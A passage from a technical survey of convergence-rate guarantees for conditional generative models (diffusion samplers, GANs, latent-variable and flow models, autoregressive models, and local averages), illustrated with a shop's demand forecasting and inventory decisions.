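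If the second derivative of a cost with respect to the outcome is bounded, the cost behaves like a test function with γ = 2, and the three-bracket proof works with the γ = 2 distance in place of W1. Halving the resulting bound on excess risk takes 128 times as much data, compared with 360 times for the W1 bound. The newsvendor cost has a kink where demand equals the order, so it can use only γ = 1. The estimator that attains the faster rate combines least squares with adversarial training, which fits a distribution by reducing its error on the worst test function. It is again not a diffusion model.

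## Guarantees for finitely many sampling steps, and what they assume about training

The rates for conditional diffusion models assume an idealized procedure in which the network exactly minimizes the training loss over a class of networks and the sampler moves continuously through noise time. In practice, gradient descent stops somewhere short of the minimum, and the sampler takes a finite number of steps, each of which requires one evaluation of the network. Theory now covers finite steps fairly well, but gradient training only in special cases.

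### Putting the training loss on the sampling grid

A sampler with N steps visits the noise times t_N = T, …, t₁ in turn and evaluates the fitted score only there. Zhu analyses a sampler that holds the score fixed during each step and solves the rest of the equation exactly. To go from t_k down to t_(k−1), a step of length h, it replaces y with

e^(h/2)·y + 2(e^(h/2) − 1)·ŝ(y, x, t_k) + √(e^h − 1)·Z.

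(Zhu's noise time runs twice as fast as Fu and colleagues'. The formulas and numbers here use the slower clock.)

Sampling theory bounds the KL divergence between the true and generated distributions by a sum of three errors:

- **Initialization:** the KL divergence between the distribution of Y(T) and the standard normal from which the sampler starts.
- **Score:** Σ_k h_k · E‖ŝ − s‖², where the fitted score ŝ and the true score s are compared at the grid times t_k.
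- **Discretization:** the integral of E‖s(Y(t), X, t) − s(Y(t_k), X, t_k)‖² over all steps, which measures how much the true score changes while the sampler holds it fixed.

The continuous-time theorems bound the integral of E‖ŝ − s‖² over all noise times, but a small integral does not imply a small sum over the sampling grid. Suppose a sampler uses 1,000 grid times between 0 and 10. The fitted score is off by 1 within a window of width one millionth around each grid time and exact everywhere else. The integral is then 0.001, but the sum over the grid, weighted by step size, is 10. A typical trained network may not have such spikes, but the network classes in these proofs allow weights large enough to produce them.

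Zhu therefore replaces the integral over t in the training loss with a sum of the score matching losses at the grid times, each weighted by its step length h_k. The expected loss of any candidate then exceeds that of the true score by exactly the score error in the list above. Under the Gaussian-factor assumption, this error shrinks at the same rate as the integrated score error in Fu and colleagues' theorem, up to logarithmic factors.

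The drawback is that the network is fitted for one grid, so a user who later wants fewer steps would have to retrain for the theorem to apply. The grid also depends on the smoothness index β, which is unknown in practice.

### How many steps are enough

The score changes fastest when little noise is left. Except for the last step, Zhu bounds the discretization error by a constant times dY² · Σ h_k²/σ(t_(k−1))⁴. For a given number of steps, this sum is smallest, up to constants, when the steps are proportional to t at small noise and equal at large noise. The error then falls like 1/N, apart from logarithms, and it stays below the score error if

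N is of order n^(2β/(dX+dY+2β)) · log n.

With this many steps, the covariate-averaged KL divergence is of order n^(−2β/(dX+dY+2β)), up to logarithmic factors, with probability approaching 1. The total variation rate is then the same as in continuous time.

For a shop with two covariates, one outcome, β = 2 and 10,000 days of data, the grid has about 1,330 steps if we set the constants to 1. With β = 1/2 it has about 57. Smoother data have a smaller statistical error, so the sampler needs more steps to be accurate enough not to add to it. For the chain of forty shops, the formula gives one or two steps, but that number means little because the hidden constant includes the factor dY² = 1,600.

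Zhu shows that this number of steps is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. Koike (2026), in *Wasserstein bounds for denoising diffusion probabilistic models via the Föllmer process*, gives a version of a KL bound by Jiao and colleagues in which the discretization error falls with the square of the step size. It requires the second derivatives of the log density at noise level σ(t) to be at most a constant divided by σ(t)². Densities with the Gaussian factor satisfy this, because the clean outcome, given the noised one, has a variance of at most order σ(t)². If the constants are 1, about a hundred steps would be enough for the single shop. Koike's bound applies to a slightly different sampler and to the distance from the slightly noised distribution, so combining it with Zhu's rate would need further proof.

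### Stopping early or running to zero

Zhu proves the same KL rate for two versions of the sampler. The full version takes every step down to noise time 0. The early-stopped version omits the last step and returns the outcome at t₁, which still contains a little noise. In the shop example, t₁ is about 0.14, so the last step is about 190 times as long as the one before it.

The early-stopped version is harder to analyse because the three-part bound compares its output with the true distribution at noise time t₁, and KL has no triangle inequality that would extend the comparison to the clean distribution. Zhu shows that, under the Gaussian-factor assumption and up to a negligible remainder, the KL divergence from the clean distribution is at most a constant times the sum of the KL divergence from the noised distribution and the chi-squared divergence between the clean and noised distributions.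 The chi-squared divergence is an average squared relative difference between the two densities.

Adding noise of size √t₁ changes a density with smoothness β below 1 by about t₁^(β/2), so the squared difference is of order t₁^β. For general β, the squared difference is of order t₁^min(2, β), and the error from the full sampler's long last step has the same bound. Zhu chooses t₁ so that both errors match the statistical error.

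Both versions therefore give the same rate for these densities. The result does not cover outcomes with isolated values, such as demand of exactly 20 or 100 kg, for which the KL divergence is infinite at every sample size.

The KL bound also has a factor of (log n)^19 when β is at most 17. This is the square of the factor in the total variation bound, so the KL bound is equally uninformative at realistic sample sizes.

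### Sampling error in Wasserstein distance

Koike directly bounds the W2 distance between the sampler's output and the target. He treats the standard diffusion sampler, DDPM, as a discretized Föllmer process. This process starts at 0 at time 0, ends at a draw of Y at time 1, and moves in between like Brownian motion conditioned on its endpoint.

The drift of the Föllmer process is a martingale, so the best forecast of its future value is its current value. Holding the drift fixed during a step therefore causes random errors that are uncorrelated across steps, with no systematic error. Over a step of length η, the random error has variance of order η³ per coordinate. Adding this over 1/η steps gives a total variance of order η² per coordinate, so the W2 error is of order √dY · η. Koike uses normal targets to prove that this order is the best possible for the sampler.

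The main theorems assume an upper bound on the curvature of the log density relative to a standard normal, at every noise level. Finite mixtures of normal distributions satisfy this. If the bound is integrable over time, the target is the image of a standard normal under a Lipschitz map, so it cannot have heavy tails or peaks separated by a region of zero density.

The bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the integrated curvature and can be enormous. Suppose demand has two equally likely normal peaks, at 20 and 100 kg, each with standard deviation 10 kg. In units of 10 kg, the factor is e^16, or about 9 million. Even with the exact score, it would take about 1.4 billion steps to reduce the bound on the discretization error to 1 kg. The actual error may be far smaller. For log-concave targets, which have a single peak, Koike replaces the exponential factor with one that depends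 on the largest variance in any direction.

**Conditions on the score.** The proof follows two samplers that share the same noise, one at y with the true score s and one at ŷ with the fitted score ŝ. The difference between the scores they use is

s(y) − ŝ(ŷ) = [s(y) − s(ŷ)] + [s(ŷ) − ŝ(ŷ)].

If the true score s changes gradually, the gap between the samplers can be bounded, but the score error is then measured at ŷ, a point the fitted sampler reaches, while training measures it at noised data. The alternative split, [s(y) − ŝ(y)] + [ŝ(y) − ŝ(ŷ)], measures the error at noised data, as training does, but requires the fitted network ŝ to change gradually. Koike proves a theorem for each split. The KL proofs, which rest on Girsanov's theorem, avoid the problem.

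Koike's theorems contain no covariate and take the score error as given, so they do not provide a rate in n. To apply them at a covariate value x, we would need a bound on the score error at that x, but training guarantees a bound only on the average error over x.

### Why the exact minimizer needs a restricted network

The unrestricted minimizer repeats the training outcomes because it can make the training loss zero when every covariate value in the data is different. At the i-th covariate value it only has to return

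(a(t)·Yᵢ − y)/σ(t)²,

which always equals the added noise, divided by −σ(t). Its best guess of the clean outcome is Yᵢ whatever the noised value is. The true score cannot reach zero loss, because a noised value leaves some doubt about the clean one. For the strawberry shop with even odds, its expected loss at t = 0.5 is about 1.2.

In this example, lower training loss leads to worse decisions. Suppose a new day has the same weather and price as a recorded day. Half the time the recorded demand was 20 kg, and a seller who trusts the model orders 20 kg, at an expected cost of €160. The other half of the time it was 100 kg, and the seller orders 100 kg, at an expected cost of €40. The average expected cost is €100, no better than stocking the mean demand.

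The proofs avoid this by limiting the network. Zhu's network grows with n at the same rate as Fu and colleagues'. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the single shop's network has about 52 weights, far too few to store 10,000 outcomes. The proof approximates the network class with a finite list of functions and shows that the average loss over n pairs is close to the expected loss for all of these functions at once. No network in the class can therefore have a low training loss just by fitting individual pairs.

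The theorem allows (log K)^9 times as many weights, or about 12 million, where K is the 52 above. With 10,000 pairs, the stated limit would not prevent memorization, and the argument works only as n grows.

Exact minimization does not cause this problem when the model has a fixed number of parameters. Chewi and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, score matching over all noise levels estimates such a model's parameters as precisely as maximum likelihood does when n is large.

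### What gradient training provably achieves

Han, Razaviyayn and Xu gave the main guarantee for gradient descent in *Neural Network-Based Score Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2024) and extended it in 2026. They consider bounded outcomes without covariates. The network has one hidden layer, and training changes only that layer's weights. It predicts the clean outcome from a noised outcome and its noise time.

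If the hidden layer is wide enough, the weights barely move from their random starting values. Training then behaves almost exactly like kernel regression, which predicts from weighted combinations of the training outcomes and has known stopping rules. Training has to stop early because each clean outcome is the average that the network should learn plus noise, and long training fits the noise too. This is separate from the sampler's early stopping time. With a stopping rule computed from the data, the squared error is of order n^(−2/(dY+3)), up to logarithms.

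This is the classical rate for learning a Lipschitz function of dY + 1 inputs, where noise time counts as one input. The theorem requires at least order n^26 hidden units. For one outcome the exponent is 27, so 1,000 examples would need about 10^81 units. Han and colleagues consider this requirement pessimistic. The error is in the predicted clean outcome, and converting it to error in the score can multiply it by up to order 1/t0², where t0 is the smallest noise time.

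They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 3,000 units on 30,000 credit card records. With plain gradient descent, it scored 0.82 for how well single columns matched the data and 0.63 for whole rows. With Adam, a standard adaptive optimizer, it scored 0.87 and 0.75. The network is much narrower than the theorem requires and has an extra layer, so the experiment does not test the theorem.

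*From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (Huang, Jiang and Wu, 2026) gives a total variation bound for residual networks, again without covariates. The bound has separate terms for the normal starting distribution, the finite number of steps, the sample size and the optimization gap, which is the difference between the loss that training reached and the minimum. The sample-size term shrinks like n^(−1/4). The paper does not show that the optimization gap is small, so the bound only describes how much imperfect training would add to the error.

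The bound also contains the square root of half the integral of the minimum loss over noise times. More data cannot remove this term. If the outcome is standard normal, the true score has expected loss 1/σ(t)² − 1. Integrated from t = 0.01 upwards, this is 4.6, so the term is about 1.5, which is more than the largest possible total variation distance, 1. Zhu's analysis avoids the problem by subtracting the loss of the true score. Since nobody can compute that loss, the training loss does not show how accurate a model is.

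A general guarantee that efficient training finds an accurate score is probably impossible. Chewi and colleagues show that for mixtures of many normal distributions in high dimension, no algorithm can estimate the score accurately in polynomial time, assuming that a problem used in cryptography is hard. Any such guarantee for gradient descent must therefore assume something more about the data. Zhu lists the optimization error as an open problem, along with the error from drawing training noise at random instead of averaging over it exactly.

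### Memorization in trained networks

Trained networks often avoid memorization even when they are large enough to memorize. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on training sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale face images. They counted a generated image as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

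With 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images. Memorization began after about 300 steps per training image, or around 1.2 million steps with 4,096 images. Doubling the network's width halved both step counts. Memorization still began later with larger datasets when every step used the whole dataset, so the delay does not arise because each image is used less often.

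They explain the delay by splitting the score that exactly minimizes the training loss into a smooth part, which is close to the true score, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular training images. Networks learn smooth functions first. With enough data for a given network, the network cannot learn the jagged part however long it trains, and the statistical proofs assume this regime. In the experiments, the networks avoided learning the jagged part in large part because training stopped in time, and the conditional rates do not cover the effect of early stopping.

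A network can memorize without being the exact minimizer. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) compares a model trained on 1,000 small photographs with the exact minimizer for the same photographs. The trained model generates training images, but at low noise levels it denoises new images differently from the exact minimizer.

Test loss may also fail to reveal memorization. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) cites work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues on a phase of training in which test loss still falls while generated samples move unusually close to the training data. The paper also cites evidence that memorization is strongest at intermediate noise levels.

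There is less evidence on models with covariates. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) analyses a simplified network and measures memorization by the training loss, which falls as the network gets wider and as the covariate becomes more informative about the outcome. The second effect is hard to interpret because, if weather and price nearly determine demand, even correct scenarios lie close to the recorded outcome for the same conditions. To detect memorization in that case, a seller would need to check whether the scenarios vary as much as demand did across several days with similar weather and price.

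## Which other generative models have comparable guarantees

Like diffusion models, generative adversarial networks (GANs), latent-variable models, flows and autoregressive models such as language models can learn to draw outcomes from P(·|x). Each type of model has its own training objective, which largely determines the distance a theorem can bound.

Several of these methods fit a conditional generator G, which turns a covariate x and random noise η directly into an outcome G(η, x). If the coach party stops at the strawberry shop half the time, G can return 100 kg when a standard normal η is positive and 20 kg otherwise. On fine days, when the party stops 90% of the time, G can return 100 kg when η is above −1.28 and 20 kg otherwise.

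### Adversarial training

A conditional GAN compares real pairs (X, Y) with generated pairs (X, G(η, X)). It trains a second network, the discriminator, to make its average output differ as much as possible between the two kinds of pairs, and trains the generator G to remove that difference.

Zhou, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Conditional Sampling*, match the two joint distributions in KL divergence. They prove that the generator's distribution converges to P(·|x) as n grows, but not how fast. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein Generative Learning of Conditional Distribution*, explain that a rate is hard to derive from KL, and that KL makes little sense for outcomes without a density. They therefore replace KL with W1 and solve

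min over G, max over D of (1/n) Σᵢ [D(Xᵢ, G(ηᵢ, Xᵢ)) − D(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)],

where the discriminator D has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 1. By the dual form, the maximum over all such functions is the W1 distance between the two sets of pairs, so the training loss approximates the distance itself.

For bounded data, their theorem bounds the expected W1 distance between the joint distributions of (X, Y) and (X, Ĝ(η, X)), where Ĝ is the fitted generator, by a term of order √(dX + dY) · n^(−1/(dX+dY)). It assumes no smoothness. If the pairs lie on a set of lower dimension, that dimension replaces dX + dY in the exponent. Halving the bound takes eight times as much data for the single shop and 4.4 trillion times as much for the chain of forty shops.

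The proof adds up four errors:

- the error from using a network as the discriminator instead of every Lipschitz function;
- the smallest training loss that a generator can reach;
- the distance between the n real pairs and the distribution they came from;
- the distance between the n generated pairs and the distribution that the generator produces on new noise.

The theorem's generator is so large that it can map each training noise value ηᵢ exactly to Yᵢ, so the smallest training loss is zero. Liu and colleagues point out that such a generator can ignore the covariate. This creates a problem for the last error, because the proof treats the n generated pairs as a fresh sample from the generator, although training fitted the generator to those same noise values.

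The gap matters because a generator that ignores the covariate can solve the training problem exactly. Its training loss is zero, but its forecast for a new day does not depend on the weather. Suppose the coach party stops on 90% of fine days and 10% of other days, and half of all days are fine. The generator then forecasts a 50% chance of a stop every day, and its W1 error is about 32 kg however large n becomes. The theorem as printed in December 2021 therefore cannot hold for every solution of the training problem.

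Practitioners usually draw fresh noise at every training step, which rules out this solution. A large enough generator can then memorize the data, as an unrestricted diffusion model does, by returning Yᵢ for every noise value when the covariate is Xᵢ. A sound proof therefore has to limit the generator's size.

Later papers give slower rates. *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* cites a rate of n^(−1/(1+dX+dY)) for the method of Liu and colleagues. *Wasserstein Generative Regression* (2023), which adds a regression loss to a conditional GAN, reports a slower rate than an earlier GAN bound because of the noise dimension. Its distributional bound is also for the joint distribution.

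### Why a joint bound is not enough

The excess-risk inequality depends on the covariate-averaged error, E[W1(P(·|X), P̂(·|X))]. Liu and colleagues bound this error by claiming that it never exceeds the W1 distance between the joint distributions. *Conditional Wasserstein Distances with Applications in Bayesian OT Flow Matching* (Chemseddine, Hagemann and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error is always at least as large as that distance, and gives a two-point counterexample to the claim.

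In the shop example, suppose the coach party comes on every fine day and never on other days, but the model has learned the reverse. Its forecast is then off by 80 kg every day. Code fine weather as 1 and other weather as 0. Swapping these labels turns the learned pairs into the true ones and moves each pair by only one unit, so the joint W1 distance is 1. At a cost of €4 per missing kilogram and €1 per unsold kilogram, the seller loses €320 on each fine day and €80 on each other day, or €200 on average. The bound 2L · W1, computed with the joint distance, would give €8.

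Chemseddine and colleagues define a conditional Wasserstein distance in which probability mass cannot move along the covariate, and prove that its W1 version equals the error averaged over the covariate. The test functions in its dual form must have slope at most 1 in the outcome but may change arbitrarily with the covariate.

This suggests training a GAN with the Lipschitz constraint on the outcome alone, but with finite data the discriminator also needs some constraint on the covariate. If all n covariate values differ and the discriminator can vary freely between them, the maximum in the training problem becomes the average of |Yᵢ − G(η, Xᵢ)|. The generator that minimizes the expected value of this average returns the conditional median every time, which would be 100 kg on fine days.

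A joint bound controls the conditional error if the true and learned distributions both change gradually with x and the covariates are spread evenly. Averaging a test function over covariates within a distance δ then changes the conditional error by at most order δ and limits the test function's slope in x to order 1/δ. The conditional error is therefore at most of order δ + W/δ, where W is the joint W1 distance. This bound is smallest at δ = √W, so a joint rate of n^(−r) guarantees a conditional rate of n^(−r/2).

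This problem does not arise with KL divergence. If two joint distributions have the same covariate distribution, the chain rule makes the KL divergence between them equal to the average KL divergence between their conditional distributions. The consistency result of Zhou and colleagues therefore avoids this error.

Adversarial training can reach the best possible rate, as the estimator in *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* does by splitting each test function into coarse and fine parts and estimating their expected values separately. That estimator is very different from the GANs in common use. *One-shot Conditional Sampling* (2025) avoids the potentially unstable min–max problem by minimizing a single kernel-based discrepancy.

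### Latent-variable models trained by likelihood

Kumar, Yang and Lin (2024), in *A Likelihood Based Approach to Distribution Regression Using Conditional Deep Generative Models*, study the model

Y = G(Z, X) + ε,

where Z is a hidden random input with a known distribution and ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The density of Y given x is the average, over Z, of a normal density centred at G(Z, x). Training chooses a network for G and a value of σ that together nearly maximize the likelihood of the observed outcomes.

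The noise is essential. If every outcome is exactly 20 or 100 kg, a model can raise its likelihood without limit by narrowing its peaks around those two values, even if its odds are wrong. A model with odds of 99% to 1% and peaks five times narrower scores as well as one with the correct even odds. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) explains that, without covariates, too much noise hides the shape of the data and too little can make the estimate inconsistent. Kumar and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on σ and recommend adding a little noise to data that lie very close to a surface.

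Their guarantee concerns the Hellinger distance, the root of the integrated squared difference between the square roots of two densities. With the usual normalization this distance is at least as large as TV, so a Hellinger bound also bounds excess risk for bounded costs. The covariate-averaged error has two parts:

- An estimation error of order √(N/n), where N is the number of weights in the network, up to logarithms.
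- An approximation error of δ/σ, where δ is the largest error of the best network in the class. Shifting a normal density by δ changes it noticeably only if δ is comparable to σ.

If G has smoothness β and its hardest component depends on t variables, a network with about δ^(−t/β) weights achieves error δ. With σ fixed, balancing the two parts gives the rate n^(−β/(2β+t)). If σ shrinks like n^(−α), the rate is n^(−(β−tα)/(2β+t)). With β = 2 and t = 3, the bound no longer shrinks as n grows once α reaches 2/3.

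The number t can be much smaller than the dimension of the data. Suppose demand at each of the forty shops is a smooth function of the weather, the price and one hidden factor shared by the whole chain, plus independent noise. Then t = 3, and if β = 2, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data. For diffusion models with the same dimensions and smoothness index, the TV theorem of Fu and colleagues requires 8.4 million times as much data to halve the error, but it also covers distributions without this structure. The constants in the likelihood bound still depend on the number of shops.

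Kumar and colleagues also bound the Wasserstein error of the noise-free outcome G(Z, x), at a rate that depends only on t and β. To see how such a rate arises, suppose the outcomes lie exactly on a surface, and we add normal noise of known size σ before training. Adding or removing the noise moves each distribution by at most order σ in W1. The W1 distance between the noised distributions is at most of the order of the Hellinger error, up to logarithms. Choosing σ to minimize the total makes both parts of order n^(−β/(2(β+t))). With β = 2 and t = 3 this is n^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data.

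The theorem does not cover the way such models are usually trained. The likelihood contains an average over the hidden input that is usually impractical to compute, so variational autoencoders, the best-known models of this kind, maximize a lower bound on the likelihood instead. The theorem does not account for the gap between this bound and the likelihood. But it allows a small shortfall from the maximum likelihood, whereas the diffusion theorems assume exact minimization.

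The smoothness condition also excludes the strawberry shop example, because a continuous G applied to a normal Z cannot produce both 20 and 100 kg without also producing every value in between.

### Flow matching and the growth of velocity errors

A flow model also starts from normal noise and moves it gradually towards an outcome, but it adds no further noise. It solves the ordinary differential equation dy/dt = v(y, x, t) from t = 0 to t = 1. In the common straight-line version, training mixes an outcome Y with noise Z, Y(t) = tY + (1 − t)Z, and fits the velocity v to Y − Z by least squares. As with score matching, the best fit is the average of this target given Y(t) and X.

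To see how errors grow, start two runs at the same point, one with the true velocity v and the other with the fitted velocity v̂. The gap between them grows at a rate of at most

|v(y) − v̂(y)| + L · gap,

where y is the position of the true run and L is the Lipschitz constant of v̂ in the outcome. The velocity error adds to the gap, and the slope of the velocity multiplies the gap that already exists. If the velocity error is always ε, the final gap is at most ε(e^L − 1)/L. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.06 when L = 3 and 22 when L = 10.

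The bound depends on the velocity error at positions that true runs visit, which is the error that training measures, but it also requires the condition on L. The KL bounds for diffusion models don't need such a condition because Girsanov's theorem compares the random steps of the two samplers. A flow takes no random steps, and two flows with slightly different velocities can produce outcomes that never coincide.

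L must be large when the outcome distribution has separated peaks. In the strawberry example, on the scale from −1 to +1, runs that start just below zero must end at −1 and those that start just above zero must end at +1. By t = 0.8, the flow has stretched distances near the centre by a factor of about 600. The bound applies this factor to every run, though few runs pass near the centre.

The size of the error in the distribution depends on the distance used to measure it. If we shift all starting points by 0.01, about 0.4% of runs end at the other peak. On the original scale, W1 is about 0.3 kg and W2 is about 5 kg. For small shifts, the W1 error is proportional to the shift and the W2 error to its square root. A W2 bound that is linear in the velocity error therefore cannot hold for two isolated peaks, which is why theorems with such bounds need a Lipschitz condition or a substitute for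 it.

Chang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Conditional Distribution Learning via Conditional Föllmer Flow*, analyse a flow that follows an ordinary differential equation from a standard normal to P(·|x). They estimate the velocity with a neural network and solve the equation by Euler's method. They prove that the W2 distance between the generated and true conditional distributions converges to zero, accounting for both the estimation error and the error from Euler's method.

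Training also requires a rule for pairing noise with outcomes. Random pairing makes the paths cross. Pairing each outcome with nearby noise, as in optimal transport, gives straighter paths that need fewer sampling steps, but it can go wrong when there are covariates. If demand is 100 kg on fine days and 20 kg otherwise, nearest pairing gives the high noise values to fine days. The network then never trains on a fine day with low noise, although the sampler will sometimes start from low noise on fine days. Chemseddine and colleagues avoid this by allowing only small movements in the covariate when they match pairs. They report better results than earlier flow methods on a mixture of normal distributions and on generating small images by class.

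### Normalizing flows and autoregressive models

A normalizing flow transforms normal noise through an invertible function that depends on x. The change-of-variables formula gives its density exactly, so training can maximize the likelihood. The model's excess log-loss is E[−log p̂(Y|X)] − E[−log p(Y|X)], where p is the true density. This equals the covariate-averaged KL divergence, so a bound on it also bounds TV and therefore the excess risk for bounded costs.

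The invertible function must stretch noise wherever the outcome density is low. Turning a standard normal into two peaks at ±0.8 with standard deviation 0.2 requires a slope of about 600 at the centre, the same factor as in the flow above. Invertible functions with bounded slopes therefore cannot produce well-separated peaks. They also cannot produce outcomes on a lower-dimensional surface, because the noise and the outcome have the same dimension.

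An autoregressive model generates an outcome one piece at a time. A language model, for example, generates a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Let y₁, …, y_T be the tokens of the outcome. The chain rule for KL gives

KL(P, P̂) = Σₜ E[KL between the true and learned distributions of yₜ, given x and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁],

where the expectation is over true sequences. Each term is the excess log-loss on one token when the model sees the true earlier tokens, as it does in training. The model can make mistakes and then continue from them when it generates, but the formula already accounts for this, much as Girsanov's theorem does for diffusion models.

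For the forty shops, suppose the model generates one rounded demand figure per shop, with an average excess log-loss of 0.0005 per figure. The KL divergence for all forty figures is then 40 × 0.0005 = 0.02, and the inequality 2·TV² ≤ KL bounds the TV distance by 0.1. For a text of 1,000 tokens with an excess of 0.01 per token, KL is 10 and the same inequality gives a bound of about 2.2, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1.

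As with diffusion models, the training loss does not show how large the excess risk is. Comparing two models on the same held-out data is easier, because the difference in their average log-loss is an unbiased estimate of the difference in their KL divergence.

A rate in n requires a bound on the excess log-loss. If demand takes one of 100 values and there is no covariate, estimating the probabilities by counting over 10,000 days gives an excess of about 99/20,000 ≈ 0.005. But for the last of the forty shops, the context includes the weather, the price and the demand at the 39 other shops, so almost no context occurs twice. The bound then depends on an assumption about how the predictions change with the context. According to *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) give upper and lower bounds on the KL error that depend on how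 many functions are needed to approximate the assumed class of conditional densities.

Applying such a bound to a trained transformer, the network behind most language models, would also require a proof that training comes close to the best network in the class. Two further obstacles for language are that documents are not independent draws of (X, Y) and that users often lower the sampling temperature, which sharpens the distribution. At a temperature of one half, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 98.8% and 1.2%, so even a model that had learned the true distribution exactly would sample from a different one.

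A Wasserstein bound needs a distance between sequences, and there is no obvious one for tokens. For numerical outcomes, W1 ≤ D · TV applies, but the diameter D is large. If demand at each of 40 shops varies over 100 kg and we add up the distances over all shops, D is 4,000 kg, so a TV error of 0.1 only guarantees that W1 is at most 400 kg.

### Averages over similar days

Some of the simplest methods have some of the strongest guarantees. Park and colleagues show that drawing at random from similar past days attains the minimax rate in W1, and the kernel estimator of Li and colleagues attains it in TV. Neither method relies on a training algorithm finding the best network.

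Their weakness is that they gain little from smoothness in the covariate. Suppose mean demand is a curved function of temperature, and the shop averages over days within h degrees. The curvature makes the average off by order h², even if the function has many more derivatives. Canceling this error requires negative weights on some days. Hong and colleagues prove a matching limit on decisions. If a rule minimizes a weighted average of past costs, with nonnegative weights that depend only on the covariates, its worst-case expected excess risk shrinks no faster than n^(−4/(dX+4)). Drawing scenarios from past days with the same weights leads to the same decisions, so the limit also applies to those generators. Halving this risk takes at least 2.8 times as much data with two covariates and at least 64 times as much with twenty.

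Liu and colleagues compared their GAN with classical estimators on simulated data with 5,000 pairs and 100 covariates, only two or five of which mattered. The table gives the mean squared errors of the estimated conditional mean and standard deviation for the GAN and a nearest-neighbour kernel method.

| Simulated outcome | GAN: mean | GAN: standard deviation | Nearest neighbours: mean | Nearest neighbours: standard deviation |
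|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive normal noise | 1.10 | 0.24 | 2.49 | 0.43 |
| Multiplicative noise | 3.71 | 3.52 | 6.09 | 9.33 |
| Mixture of two normals | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The GAN was better in five of the six comparisons, even though the proof of its published rate is faulty. It probably benefited from networks much smaller than those in the theorem. In another of their experiments, with 5,000 pairs and two outcome coordinates, the generator had hidden layers of 30 and 20 units. The theorem requires width² × depth to be at least 120,000, but this network has at most 1,800, which leaves it little capacity to memorize the noise. On 490 test wines, the GAN's 90% prediction intervals for a quality score contained the true score 90.8% of the time, but this average is weak evidence of coverage for any single type of wine.

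### The guarantees side by side

Each guarantee applies to a specific estimator and a specific class of distributions, so the rates in the table cannot be used to rank the families. For two covariates, one outcome and smoothness 2, diffusion models have an upper bound on excess risk of order n^(−1/3), and weighted averages of past costs have a lower bound of order n^(−2/3). These bounds do not show which method is better, because the excess risk of diffusion models may be smaller than their upper bound and that of weighted averages may be larger than their lower bound. A family without a proven rate may still perform well, because a rate may be harder to prove for it. The smoothness index also refers to different objects: the density for diffusion models, the generator for latent-variable models, and the change in distribution with the covariate for local averages.

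| Family | Distance | Rate or result, up to logarithms | Main assumptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, Tang and colleagues | W1, covariate-averaged | larger of n^(−1/(2+dX/αX)) and n^(−(1+1/αY)/(2+dX/αX+dY/αY)) | smooth density with a positive lower bound; exact training | proved; the best possible rate |
| GAN with KL loss, Zhou and colleagues | convergence in distribution | consistent | mild conditions | proved, without a rate |
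| GAN with W1 loss, Liu and colleagues | W1, joint | n^(−1/(dX+dY)) | bounded data; exact training | gap in the proof; the step to conditional error fails |
| Adversarial training with least squares, *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* | TV, W1 and others | minimax | smooth density, or smooth surface | proved; not a standard GAN |
| Latent-variable likelihood, Kumar and colleagues | Hellinger, covariate-averaged | n^(−β/(2β+t)) at fixed noise | smooth generator whose components depend on few variables; near-maximal likelihood | proved; does not cover variational training |
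| Flow, Chang and colleagues | W2 | convergence | fitted velocity; finite Euler steps | proved, including step error |
| Normalizing flow or autoregressive model | KL, covariate-averaged | equal to the excess log-loss | the model assigns a probability or density to every outcome | exact identity; a rate needs a bound on the excess log-loss |
| Local average of past outcomes, Park and colleagues | W1, covariate-averaged | n^(−1/(2+dX/β+(dY−2)+)) | distribution changes gradually in W1 | proved; the best possible rate for its class |
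| Kernel estimator, Li and colleagues | TV, covariate-averaged | n^(−1/(2+dX/β+dY/τ)) | density smooth in the outcome; distribution changes gradually in TV | proved; the best possible rate for its class |

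## Inventory decisions from generated scenarios

A shop can decide how much to stock without learning the distribution of demand, by estimating tomorrow's expected cost for each possible order from what that order would have cost on past days. Hong and colleagues compare this direct approach with a generative one, in which a conditional diffusion model produces m demand scenarios given tomorrow's weather and price, and the shop picks the order with the lowest average cost over them. They bound the excess risk of both approaches and test them on three inventory problems whose costs are convex in the decision.

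### Model error and sampling error

Let ẑₘ be the decision that minimizes the average cost over m scenarios, and ẑ the plug-in decision, which uses the whole learned distribution. The three-bracket argument behind the W1 inequality, applied to ẑₘ, gives

h(ẑₘ) − h(z*) ≤ [ĥ(ẑₘ) − ĥ(ẑ)] + 2 · (largest value of |h(z) − ĥ(z)| over all decisions z).

The bracketed term is the scenario-sampling error, the extra cost of planning with m draws from the learned distribution instead of the distribution itself. The other term is the model error, which remains no matter how many scenarios the shop generates.

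The main theorem of Hong and colleagues uses total variation distance (TV) to bound the average model error for costs between −M and M. They use W1 only in a remark, for costs that are Lipschitz in the outcome.

For one fixed decision, the average cost over m scenarios is typically off by at most M/√m. But the optimizer searches all decisions and tends to pick one that the scenarios happen to flatter, so the proof has to bound the error at every decision at once. It does this with a sequence of ever finer grids of decisions. Suppose that one unit of movement in the decision changes the cost by at most G, that the feasible set has diameter D, and that the decision has dZ coordinates. The expected sampling error is then at most

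(2M + 36 · G · D · √(dZ · ln 2)) / √m.

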